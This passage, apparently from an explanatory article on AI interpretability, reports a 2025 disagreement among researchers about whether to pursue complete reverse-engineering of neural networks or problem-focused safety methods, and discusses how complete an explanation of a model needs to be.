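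Researchers disagree about how to respond. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now preferred to work on specific safety problems and judge methods by whether they helped solve them. Leo Gao, who worked on the sparse transformer study, argued the same month that full understanding was still worth pursuing, partly because it should hold up better in untested situations.

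How complete an explanation of a model must be depends on its purpose. Simon and colleagues remark, about theories of training, that a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world and of little use. An engineer who wants to know why a model answered "Austin" can ignore most of its weights, but someone who has to guarantee that a model will never take a certain action must first show that any weights they ignore make no difference.
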